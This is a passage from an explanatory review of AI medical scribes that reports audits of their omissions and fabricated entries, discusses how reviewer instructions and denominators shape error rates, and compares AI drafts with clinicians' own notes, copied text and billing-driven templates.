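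The researchers tested it on the 3,000 primary care visits from their audit of missing facts. Completeness against the clinicians' notes was 46.9% with no questions, 48.2% with one and 48.8% with up to five. The gain was much larger for assigning diagnosis codes, where the F1 score against the billed codes rose from 31.4 to 44.3. The same model wrote the drafts, asked the questions and answered them in place of a clinician. When answering, it had access to the reference notes or the billed codes, so a real clinician would probably do less well. The researchers did not measure how long a busy doctor would take to answer the questions, or whether doctors would answer them at all.

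A gain of two points is small, given that the team's audit suggested short questions could fill nearly half of the gap. One reason may be that the system seldom asked. Runs with limits of one, three and five questions could have produced 27,000 questions about notes but produced only 9,088. The model was prompted to stop once the draft adequately covered the transcript, which doesn't include findings that nobody said aloud. The system also looks for gaps in the draft, so questions help only if the first draft leaves those gaps open. If the draft already contains an invented "lungs clear", the system has no obvious reason to ask about the lungs.

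Of 21,309 rounds of question, answer and update across both tasks, 1,834 (9%) lowered the score. In 40% of these rounds, the answer contained nothing new, but the model rewrote the draft anyway and made it worse. In 32%, the answer added a detail that the source didn't document, such as a dose or a side of the body. A real clinician may know such a detail, but might also guess if a question requires it.

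The 9% counts only note updates that lowered completeness, so it is not a fabrication rate. Completeness falls only when a note loses a fact. An update that added an unsupported dose and kept everything else would therefore not count as harmful, and the number of updates that introduced unsupported detail could be higher.

Cohen and colleagues recommend leaving the draft alone when an answer adds nothing, and not asking about facts that the draft has already settled. Fatehi and colleagues built a stricter safeguard into their own revision system, which replaces only the sections with a flagged problem and copies the others unchanged. They had first told the model to preserve the good sections, but that wasn't enough. Simple questions should also keep the burden down, since yes-or-no and single-fact questions produced nearly all of the improvement in Amazon's notes.

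### Checking the draft against a graph of the conversation

A knowledge graph stores facts as linked items and could in principle hold a patient's record. The graph that Hossain and colleagues tested contains only what a model extracted from the visit transcript, so it can't supply an allergy recorded only in the chart. Software checks the finished draft against the graph, lists the medical concepts that the draft lacks, and quotes up to two passages of the conversation for each. A model then adds a short sentence for each concept that the quoted passages support.

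Recall rose in every condition tested, by 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points when measured by claims. Precision against the therapists' notes fell, from an average of 26.3% to 22.0% on the rehabilitation sessions with the narrative prompt, and F1 fell slightly as well. Much of the fall in precision reflects true statements that therapists chose to leave out, because they write short notes. To separate these from inventions, the researchers had a model check 4,703 added claims against the transcripts, and it found support for 75.0%. The other quarter were either unsupported or misjudged by the model, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

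The revisions added many claims for a small benefit. On average, they added about 35 claims to each note, while a therapist's whole note contained about 19. Around nine of the 35 had no confirmed support, and the researchers estimated that the method recovered about one of the therapist's claims per note. A clinician would have to read all 35 additions to find the nine that might be false.

Checking for missing facts after drafting may still be safer than extracting facts first and writing the note from them. When Asgari and colleagues added an extraction step before drafting, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with the weaker of their two templates. The two studies used different models and visits, so they don't show which order is better.

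Neither order can recover information that nobody said aloud. A panel of five models judged that 475 of the 862 claims in the therapists' notes had no support in the transcript, often because the claims came from watching the patient walk or taking a measurement. Drafts by the larger Qwen model still matched 17.3% of these claims before any revision. Some of the matches are probably reasonable inferences or errors by the panel, because the figure drops to 7.6% for claims that all five models agreed were unsupported. The rest may be correct guesses.

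## Running an audit and reading its error rate

Planted gaps can reveal that a scribe fills a particular field with invented text. Measuring how often its notes contain fabricated entries requires an audit, in which reviewers check the notes from a sample of visits. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range reflects real differences between systems. Much of the rest probably comes from the audit instrument, meaning everything that turns a set of notes into an error count: the sampling, the evidence, the reviewers, their instructions and their thresholds.

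### An audit in seven steps

1. Sample visits by a fixed rule, such as every twentieth visit for each clinician, before anyone has read the notes. If the sample includes extra telephone visits or complicated patients, weight the results back to the clinic's usual mix.
2. Keep the audio and the first draft of every note, along with the template, the date and the software version. The signed note can't replace the draft, because the clinician may have deleted a fabricated entry or added facts of her own.
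3. Choose the evidence: the audio, a careful transcript and whatever parts of the chart the software could read.
4. Search every note for candidate errors, one kind at a time. For omissions, work from a list of facts that someone drew up before reading the note.
5. Give each candidate to a second reviewer who doesn't know which product wrote the note. Mix in some false alarms to check that this reviewer rejects them.
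6. Have two clinicians grade the harm that each confirmed error could do, using a written scale.
7. Report the share of notes with at least one error, the number of distinct errors per note and the share of visits affected, each with a 95% interval.

The vendor's transcript is the most convenient evidence for step 3, but it can mislead. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes. Compared with a professional transcription, the transcripts from four of the scribes averaged 13.9 errors per visit that could affect the note, and about a fifth of those errors reached it. An auditor with only the vendor's transcript would pass those errors in the note as supported, and would flag a correct entry if the note was right where the transcript was wrong. The fifth scribe supplied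 an edited summary instead of a transcript, so its users would need the audio.

The interval in step 7 has to allow for visits that produce several notes, because notes from the same conversation tend to share errors. Fox and colleagues had four notes for nearly every consultation in their census of three scribes. They drew 142 consultations at random from their 142, allowing repeats, and recalculated the error rate from all the notes those consultations had produced. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A hospital where a few doctors write most of the notes could draw doctors instead of consultations.

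### The census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools. They ran the three commercial products on 57 mock consultations from PriMock57, 45 from ACI-Bench and 40 they wrote themselves. One product generated two notes per consultation, and the three products generated 565 notes in total.

Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times, once for each of 11 kinds of error and once for anything else, and proposed 13,678 candidate errors. It rated 7,780 as unimportant, and nobody checked those. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, tried to refute each of the remaining 5,898, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings. Because the searches overlapped, they represent about 265 distinct errors.

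Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one verified failure. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8% (20.8% to 29.0%). Both figures also count omissions and misplaced text, so neither is a rate of fabricated entries.

The overall error rate depends heavily on the mix of visits in the audit. The rate was 43.4% for notes from PriMock57, 28.3% for ACI-Bench and 18.3% for the 30 scenarios that the researchers had filled with traps. It was 13.5% for the ten scenarios whose author didn't know about the traps.

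The rate also varied by product, at 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. This isn't a fair ranking, because the product with the lowest rate received written transcripts while the others received audio. Excluding the invented identities and dates reverses the order of the other two, to 31.9% and 30.3%.

Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing which candidates the AI panel had accepted. A physician author upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician with no other part in the study upheld 12 of 12, which suggests that the census contains few false alarms. But the samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated as important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. In total, they turned down only one of 46 items. They may have judged every item correctly, or they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. The samples contained no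 deliberately false candidates to test for this, which is why step 5 includes some.

Checking all 5,898 candidates by hand would have taken about 270 hours at the outside clinician's pace of 44 minutes for 16 items. The model calls for the whole census cost about $530. Using the same method on real visits would mean sending every transcript to two AI companies, so a hospital would need data agreements with both.

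### Four smaller or older audits

In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 real visit notes and rated 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports hallucinations in 11.5% of the rated drafts and omissions in 18%. In 5.3%, the doctor judged that an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

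Doctors who rate notes about their own patients know things no recording contains, such as what they heard through the stethoscope. But the ratings are weak where they rely on memory, because the survey didn't require doctors to check the recording, and they typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit. The doctors rated a median of 11 drafts each, although the hospital had asked for 20, and the drafts they picked may not have been typical.

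The survey covered "inaccurate, undiscussed, hallucinated information", so a correct guess wouldn't count. If the cough patient's lungs were clear, his doctor would have had no reason to report "lungs clear". The results also exclude errors with a harm score of 0, such as advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave. For both reasons, 11.5% is probably lower than the share of drafts with a fabricated entry.

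Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, with two doctors on each note and a senior clinician to settle disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%) and graded 84 of those as major. The doctors also marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as wrongly left out of the notes.

This is careful work on a large scale, but the 1.47% doesn't describe any one product. It pools 18 experiments with 25 notes each. Most of the experiments tested different prompts and workflows for GPT-4, but one used notes that clinicians had written, and another had the model revise notes with known errors. Tortus AI, the vendor that employed the researchers, also supplied the senior clinicians who had the final say.

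Biro and colleagues made scripts from recordings of 11 real visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud to two commercial AI scribes while a researcher read the patient's, then the residents checked the drafts for errors. They found 127 errors in 31 of 44 drafts (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, while additions made up 4% and 11%. A senior physician had edited the scripts for clarity, which made the task easier than it would be in a clinic. The residents had no list of expected facts, so they may have overlooked some omissions.

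Anderson and colleagues did use a list. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* describes how two clinical experts had drawn it up for an earlier study, from the transcripts and the storyboards used to train the actors. On average, the five scribes omitted or misreported 26.3% of the listed elements, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions. The free product had an error rate of 46.1%, compared with 16.7% to 23.3% for the four commercial ones. Only 35.8% of the elements were correct in all five products' notes.

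A list of expected elements is better for finding omissions than fabrications. If a scribe makes up a test result that isn't on the list, there is no element to mark wrong. Anderson and colleagues noticed fabricated test results when they read through the errors, but they didn't report a separate rate for them.

Two clinicians graded the potential harm of each error in that study, and their scores were within one point of each other for 98.1% of elements. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the scale had only five levels and the calculation covered every element, including the many that a scribe had reported correctly.

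### The same candidates under a different instruction

Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings in the census, compared with 54% to 83% in the audits by Biro and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues. To see how much the review standard could affect such results, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review again the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of their notes.

Under the original instruction, the reviewer had to refute a candidate "if at all defensible" and reject it when uncertain. Under the new one, the reviewer had to keep a candidate if "a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected", even if the error was minor or arguable. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

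| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates kept, of 1,295 | Notes with at least one, of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute if defensible | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute if defensible | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Full panel of both, with a tiebreak | Refute if defensible | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of candidates that were verified from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of notes with a verified failure rose from about a quarter to nearly all, although the notes were the same. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 under the original instruction had a smaller effect, doubling the share of notes with a verified failure.

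Neither instruction gives the true error rate. The first misses errors that clinicians consider genuine, as the 13 rejected candidates suggest, and the second counts matters of style that would harm no patient. But every candidate that the full panel accepted also passed the lenient review, so the two standards differ mainly in their threshold for what counts as an error.

Where an audit draws the line affects some kinds of error much more than others. The panel kept 4.3% of the sampled candidates for text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer kept 88.5%. In the full census, the panel verified 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabricated content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A reviewer can check the transcript for an invented fact, but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and that judgement is easier to dispute. A strict audit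 can therefore make fabrication look like the main problem and omission look rare, even if the scribe leaves out a great deal.

The instruction given to reviewers can also exaggerate the differences between products. Under the original instruction, the share of candidates verified was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient one, it was only 1.2 times as high, and the two worst products changed places. Error rates from two vendors are therefore comparable only if the same reviewers applied the same instruction to both. A hospital that repeats an audit after a software update should also have some of the old notes reviewed again, because AI reviewers can vary from run to run. Fox and colleagues ran their panel only once, so they don't know how much its results vary.

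### Converting a sentence rate into a note rate

The main results of the five audits have different denominators.

| Audit | Main result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 31.3% with a verified failure | Notes |
| Taylor | 11.5% with a hallucination | Notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% hallucinated | Sentences in the notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% omitted | Sentences in the transcripts |
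| Biro and colleagues | 70% with an error | Notes |
| Anderson and colleagues | 26.3% missing or wrong | Elements on a list |

A fabrication rate of 1.47% of sentences may be worse than one of 11.5% of notes, because each note contains many sentences. If each sentence independently has a probability p of being fabricated, a note with n sentences contains at least one fabricated sentence with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1.47%, that is 1 − 0.9853⁴⁰, or about 45%, for a note with 40 sentences, and about 35% for one with 29, the average length of the notes that Asgari and colleagues checked.

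Fabricated sentences tend to cluster. A scribe that invents a telephone examination may write several false sentences about it, and a poor recording can affect a whole note. Suppose 100 notes have 40 sentences each, and 59 of the 4,000 sentences are fabricated. About 45 notes contain at least one fabricated sentence if they are scattered at random, but only about 20 do if they come in groups of three.

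Errors in the audits do seem to cluster. One of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, in which the model extracted facts before drafting, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total across all 450 notes. The drafts in Biro and colleagues' study averaged 2.9 errors each. If those errors had been scattered at random, about 94% of the drafts would have had at least one, but only 70% did.

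Converting a sentence rate into a note rate therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed across notes. An auditor who has the notes can count both. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products, reports neither rate. It uses a tick to show that a type of error occurred at least once, so a scribe that left something out of one note gets the same tick as a scribe that left something out of every note.

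The 3.45% omission rate is even easier to misread, because it is a share of all the sentences in the transcript, including greetings, repetition and small talk that no note needs. It does not mean that the notes were 96.55% complete. The transcripts averaged 110 sentences, and the doctors marked about 3.8 of them per visit as wrongly omitted. If only 40 of the 110 sentences contained something that belonged in the note, nearly 10% of the relevant content was missing.

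Two audits that use the same unit can agree fairly well. The census found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at UC Davis. But the visits, products and reviewers were all different, so the match could be a coincidence.

### What zero errors in a sample of 300 shows

Suppose a vendor reports that reviewers checked 300 notes and found no fabricated entries. If 1% of all notes had one, the chance of drawing 300 clean notes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is therefore 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit. A hospital that produces 50,000 notes a year could have up to 500 with a fabricated entry.

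That limit assumes that the 300 notes came from separate visits chosen at random and that the reviewers caught every fabrication. It rises quickly when those assumptions fail.

| What the reviewers checked | Highest plausible share of notes with a fabricated entry |
|---|---|
| 300 notes, with every fabrication caught | 1% |
| 300 notes, with half of the affected notes caught | 2% |
| 300 sentences from 10 notes | 26% |

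The result also applies only to the kinds of visit in the sample. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 notes from face-to-face visits still doesn't know whether the scribe invents examinations in notes from telephone visits. The result also leaves out errors that nobody looked for. Fox and colleagues, for example, didn't search for stigmatising language, and they report it as "not measured" instead of as zero.

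A small sample can be misleading. In their pilot, a model checked 15 omission candidates that the panel had rejected and found none that were rejected because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. In a later sample of 40, it found ten.

Comparing two products takes more notes than many buyers might expect. The 115 notes in the re-review gave a failure rate of 27.8%, with an interval of 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish products whose failure rates differ by ten percentage points. By the standard formula, an audit needs about 290 notes from each product, all from separate visits, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 30% and 20%.

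### The effect that no audit isolates

None of these audits shows whether a vendor's completeness target leads to fabricated entries, because auditors see the finished product and usually don't know what the vendor trained it to do. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study in which clinicians audited their own notes, explains that evaluators have to rely on the output because development is proprietary and varies between products.

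Comparing products doesn't isolate the effect of a completeness target, because a better scribe can be both more complete and more accurate. In Anderson and colleagues' audit, the free product wrote the shortest notes, omitted the most (34.1% of the listed elements) and stated the most incorrectly (6.9%). The product with the longest notes stated only 0.9% incorrectly. A completeness target could still be harmful, because the products probably differed in their speech recognition, language models and templates, and any of these differences could hide the target's effect.

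Asgari and colleagues came closer by changing the prompt while keeping the model and the transcripts the same. In one series of four experiments, they added instructions to be "highly detailed", to include all important negatives and to follow set headings. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0, while hallucinations went from 4 to 3. This is encouraging, but the prompt also told the model to include only what the transcript strictly mentioned, and they changed several instructions at once. With 25 notes per experiment, they could easily have missed a modest increase in fabrication. A prompt also differs from a training reward, which can teach a model habits that contradict its instructions.

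A hospital can count omissions and fabricated entries in the same set of notes to see whether the more complete notes contain more fabrications. This wouldn't show whether the scribe's training target caused them, because the hospital can't retrain a vendor's scribe with a different target and compare the results.

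## Comparing AI notes with notes clinicians write

An AI scribe's error rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, because clinicians' own notes also contain entries that nothing in the visit supports. Several research teams have measured how often such entries appear by observing or recording visits and comparing them with notes written without AI.

### Watching the visit, then reading the note

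Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) placed observers in two teaching hospital emergency departments between 2016 and 2018 for their study *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*. The observers shadowed resident physicians, recorded their conversations with patients and ticked off each examination step on a form. The residents believed the study was about how they took histories and examined patients. When the researchers revealed its real purpose, 3 of the 12 residents withdrew, leaving 9 residents and 180 visits.

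In the review of systems, the residents documented a median of 14 body systems per patient, while the recordings supported a median of five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the documented systems. Much of the gap came from the stock statement that all other systems were negative, which appeared in 55% of the notes. The researchers treated it as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they ignored it, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%. Residents had covered a median of five systems when they used the statement and four when they listed each system separately.

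For the physical examination, the researchers checked only entries that implied something an observer could see. "Lungs clear to auscultation" qualified because it requires a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not. Observers confirmed 760 of the 1,429 body systems with such entries (53.2%), leaving 669 unconfirmed, or about 3.7 per note.

Some of the unconfirmed examinations may have taken place. Most of the observers were undergraduates who could have missed a quick manoeuvre, and they weren't present at every contact with the patient. A supervising physician also signed each note and may have examined the patient separately. But when a symptom could belong to more than one system, the researchers chose the classification that favoured the residents.

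The unconfirmed examinations were mostly of parts of the body unrelated to the patient's complaint.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examinations not confirmed | Heart and lung examinations not confirmed | Abdominal or genitourinary examinations not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
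| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

If one of these residents had written the note for the cough visit, "lungs clear" would probably have been reliable and "throat normal" much less so. An experienced reader may know to discount entries like "throat normal."

Human scribes made little difference to how much of the documentation was confirmed. At the hospital where scribes helped with nearly all the notes, 37% of the review of systems and 54% of the examination were confirmed, compared with 40% and 53% at the hospital without scribes. The study was too small to detect a modest effect.

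Researchers can make the same comparison in ordinary clinics without an observer in the room. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) sent actors with hidden recorders to 36 physicians and compared the recordings with 105 notes. They found 181 charted findings that had not taken place and 455 that the physicians had not charted. Ninety percent of the notes had at least one error. Omissions made up 72% of the errors, a share within the range that Biro and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues found for AI scribes.

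Feedback only slightly reduced how often clinicians documented tasks they hadn't performed. In a related project, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) sent actors posing as patients on 217 visits to 59 primary care clinicians in New Jersey, who had agreed to unannounced visits (*Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*). After two visits, each clinician got a coaching call and a report comparing their notes with recordings of the visits. The share of tracked tasks that clinicians documented without performing fell from 18% to 16%.

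Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, studied 49 real visits at Veterans Affairs clinics that used no scribes. Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. Only 15 of the 49 notes adequately covered the medical issues that patients themselves raised. The reviewers still rated the notes' accuracy at 4.0 out of 5 on average, so clinicians' notes, too, can receive a respectable rating while containing a good deal of unsupported text.

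These studies are small, and their denominators differ too much to give one human error rate. They do establish that fabricated entries in AI drafts don't by themselves show that AI has made records worse.

### Copied text, macros and payment for volume

Clinicians seldom type a whole note. In a 2017 research letter, Wang and colleagues traced the source of the text in 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians. In a typical note, the clinician had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36% from elsewhere in the record, according to ECRI (2017), a patient safety organisation. Fierce Healthcare's *UCSF Medical Center study* reports that residents typed about 12%.

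In 2010, Wrenn and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,670 hospital notes. On average, 54% of the text in progress notes and 78% of the text in sign-out notes, which doctors write for the next shift, was redundant. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* cites these figures and a much lower result from the Veterans Affairs system, where 9% of progress notes contained copied text. The Veterans Affairs study counted notes instead of words, and treated text as copied only if at least 40 consecutive words matched.

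Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, looked for ten-word matches in all 104 million notes from one Pennsylvania health system from 2015 to 2020. They found that 50.1% of the words repeated earlier text about the same patient, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Someone other than the note's author had written 45.9% of the duplicated text. The method misses paraphrases, so it probably undercounts repetition, though some matches may come from shared templates.

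Repeating text is sometimes appropriate. An allergy, for example, should appear in every relevant note. Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a sensible response to software that makes clinicians start a new document for each visit. But copying also spreads mistakes until there are too many copies to correct.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked the copied text in 173 intensive care notes that residents wrote in 2022 against drug records, scan reports, orders and other primary sources. They found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%). Most were omissions, but 201 (about 1.2 per note) were statements that conflicted with the record or were out of date. One resident had copied "No new imaging" from a two-day-old note, although the patient had received two X-rays in the past 24 hours. In 18 notes, the entire physical examination came from another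 author's note.

A single reviewer made these judgements. Only the out-of-date statements became more common as the share of copied text rose. The study doesn't show that copying caused all the errors.

Another comparison used conditions with physical findings that don't change, such as a leg amputation. According to Telecare Aware's *Paper beats the EHR rock when it's about accuracy*, researchers compared 500 admission notes from before and after a Michigan hospital introduced electronic records in 2012. The error rate was 4.4% in the paper notes and 24.4% in the electronic ones. Other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the difference, but electronic tools make it easy to insert normal examination findings for a patient whose findings can't be normal.

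A macro is a stored phrase that a clinician inserts with a click or a short code. Copy-forward starts a new note with the text of an old one, and a note that is nearly identical to an earlier one is often called cloned. Both tools made it almost effortless to add documentation, and the old US billing rules paid more for notes that documented more items. A payer's reviewer who had only the note couldn't tell whether the clinician had performed an examination or just inserted the text for it. The rules therefore rewarded documented items without penalizing false ones, like a recall score with no precision term.

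Clinicians describe this incentive openly. In *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (2026), a surgeon who designed progress note templates recalls trying to meet every financial and legal requirement, including a minimum number of examined body systems. Another said, "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" Templates built to meet such minimums may well have remained in use after the minimums were dropped.

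When Saul Weiner and colleagues compared 105 notes with recordings of the visits, 21 notes justified a higher billing level than the recording did, and four justified a lower one. Forty notes supported a level 4 visit, compared with 23 recordings. Omissions outnumbered false entries by about five to two, so errors unrelated to billing might be expected to lower the level more often than raise it. The notes more often justified a higher level, which suggests that the false entries tended to be ones that counted towards the bill.

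Berdahl and colleagues' results are less clear on this point. They chose two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure changed the residents' habits, but each resident behaved similarly at both. A habit formed in training, or a template with normal findings filled in, could produce the same notes even if the residents weren't thinking about billing. Billing rules may have shaped those templates, but the study can't test that.

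### Human and AI notes from the same recording

In 2026, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) published the comparison that covered the most AI products. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), a team led by Ashok Reddy gave recordings of five acted primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, who included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, using a ten-item, 50-point version of the PDQI-9 that also covered hallucination and bias.

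The clinicians' notes scored higher on average in all five cases. The difference was statistically significant in at least three, according to a news report on the study reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). It was largest for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 and the AI notes averaged 20.3, or about 2 out of 5 per item. The recording for that case had substantial background noise.

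Across all the cases, the AI notes scored lower than the clinicians' notes on every item. The gap was largest for thoroughness, at 1.23 points out of 5, followed by organisation and usefulness (HealthDay, 2026). The gaps were wider when the recording was noisy or the speaker wore a medical mask, according to Federal Practitioner. When speech is unclear, an AI scribe will leave things out and may also guess. The published scores don't separate omissions from guesses well enough to give a fabrication rate.

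Palm and colleagues at Suki found a much smaller difference in overall quality. Their reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, but rated the AI notes as more thorough (4.22 against 3.80 out of 5). They preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%. A buyer who asks clinicians which draft they prefer could therefore choose a product that fabricates more.

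Conditions in the study by Palm and colleagues favoured the software more than those in the VHA study. Palm and colleagues excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, and they gave the scribe limited information about the patient and clinician as well as the transcript. In each of the five specialties, only one physician wrote all the reference notes. One reviewer in obstetrics and gynaecology preferred the physician's note in 88% of cases, which may reflect that physician's writing as much as the software's performance.

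Fox and colleagues point out that a test that flags a fifth of physicians' notes for hallucinations "is characterising itself as much as the product". The physicians worked only from the recording and had never met the patients, so they couldn't have seen or felt anything that the reviewers had no evidence for. They may have misheard something, written a usual finding out of habit, or drawn an inference that a reviewer rejected. A yes-or-no rating doesn't distinguish between these possibilities or show how many unsupported statements a note contained.

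The small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, used clinicians' normal notes instead of notes written for a study.

| | VHA | Palm and colleagues | Outpatient trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 5 acted | 97 real | 18 real |
| Who wrote the human notes | Clinicians listening to the recording | Physicians listening to the recording | Clinicians in their usual practice |
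| Higher total score | Human | Human, narrowly | AI |
| More thorough | Human | AI | AI |
| More accurate | Human | Human | Human |

The human notes scored higher for accuracy in all three studies, although the margin was small in two of them. The AI notes were more thorough in two studies and less thorough in the VHA study. This difference was probably due to sound quality and to the fact that a clinician paid to write a careful note from a recording will include more than one who has patients waiting. The two studies with more thorough AI notes fit the concern that making notes more complete makes them somewhat less accurate, but in the VHA study the AI notes were worse on both measures.

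Fox and colleagues also describe a vendor preprint that compared one product's notes with clinicians' notes on 385 paired consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians checking the notes without it found errors in 6.2%. This difference between two ways of checking the same AI notes is larger than the difference between AI and human notes in many comparisons.

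Most of the problems Berdahl and colleagues observed don't arise when someone writes a note from a recording, because the writer has no old note to copy, no patient to examine and probably no billing level to reach. The VHA and Palm studies therefore compare AI drafts with human notes that are unusually free of these problems, and can't show whether buying an AI scribe would make a hospital's records more or less accurate. They also omit the clinician's review of the draft. Taylor Anderson, who led the audit of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that goes into the chart.

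A more useful trial would randomly assign visits to the clinician's normal method or to an AI scribe with normal editing, then compare the signed notes. It would need an observer in the room, as in Berdahl and colleagues' study. Reviewers with only audio would mark a lung examination performed silently as unsupported in both groups. This might happen more often with clinicians who write their own notes, because they have less reason to say findings aloud.

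### How a copied error differs from a generated one

A reviewer can usually trace a copied error to an earlier note. If a note wrongly says "No new imaging," for example, the reviewer can find the earlier note where that was true, check its date and work out when the statement stopped being true. The Epic record system labels each character in a note by origin, which let Grattan and colleagues highlight the copied text and hide the rest.

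An AI-generated error may have no source. If an AI scribe writes "lungs clear" after an examination during which the clinician said nothing, the finding can't be traced to an earlier note. A reviewer has to check the recording to confirm that nobody stated the finding, and the hospital may already have deleted the recording. Software that looks for duplicated text won't catch the error, because an invented sentence is new text, just as a correct new observation is.

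Macros are the closest human equivalent to fabricated content in AI notes. A resident who inserts "all other systems negative" after asking about only five systems has added a plausible normal finding with no evidence from the visit, much as a language model might. The phrase can be traced to a template, but that doesn't make the claim true. It counts as a fabricated entry, just as it would in an AI draft.

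AI notes and residents' notes may differ in which entries are false. The residents rarely documented an examination they hadn't done when it concerned the patient's main complaint, presumably because they knew it mattered. But the AI scribes in Fox and colleagues' census invented information relevant to the main complaint, including the examination of a rash during a telephone visit and the chest pain patient's aspirin allergy. An AI note with fewer false entries than a resident's could therefore still be more dangerous. This remains a hypothesis because nobody has yet graded the potential harm of both kinds of note on one scale.

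AI text is also harder to discount than a clinic's stock text. Regular readers of a clinic's notes learn to skim its stock examination because the same words appear for every patient, but an AI scribe can write an invented finding in new wording that fits the rest of the visit. In Federal Practitioner, the Columbia University researcher Maxim Topaz warns that plausible language can also hide omissions, because the surrounding note still reads well.

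### Whether AI drafts replace copied text or join it

Drafting from the conversation should reduce the need to copy text, and some evidence suggests that it does. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that AI-assisted notes in the network of 14 emergency departments contained less copied-forward text than other notes. Another emergency department study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026), found that notes written with an AI scribe were 690 characters shorter after adjustment for the patient's condition and other factors, a modest difference given that notes written without one averaged about 11,000 characters.

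Neither result shows that the notes became more accurate. The 14-site study didn't check for factual errors, omissions or hallucinations. Replacing an out-of-date examination with an invented one would reduce copying without making the note more accurate.

Once a clinician signs an AI draft, its contents can be copied like any other text. Suppose the doctor in the cough visit signs a note with an invented "no leg swelling". Two weeks later, a colleague copies it forward, or a scribe with access to the chart includes it in the history. A reviewer who accepts the chart as evidence would mark the new entry "stated", although its only source is the first scribe's invented text. Giving a scribe the chart fixes many omissions, but it can also make an old fabrication look like a documented fact.

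*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) used language models to test part of this chain. A writing model added overstated diagnoses to patients' notes, and other models then read the records. About 14% of the additions that were 7 to 12 words long reached the main reading model's output. One of the two writing models also produced many shorter additions, and only 6.6% of those did. The two reading models with the highest accuracy on the original records passed on overstated diagnoses most often, so a more capable model may not offer protection. The length groups were small, and the experiment didn't involve clinicians, who might have caught some of the diagnoses or copied them more faithfully.

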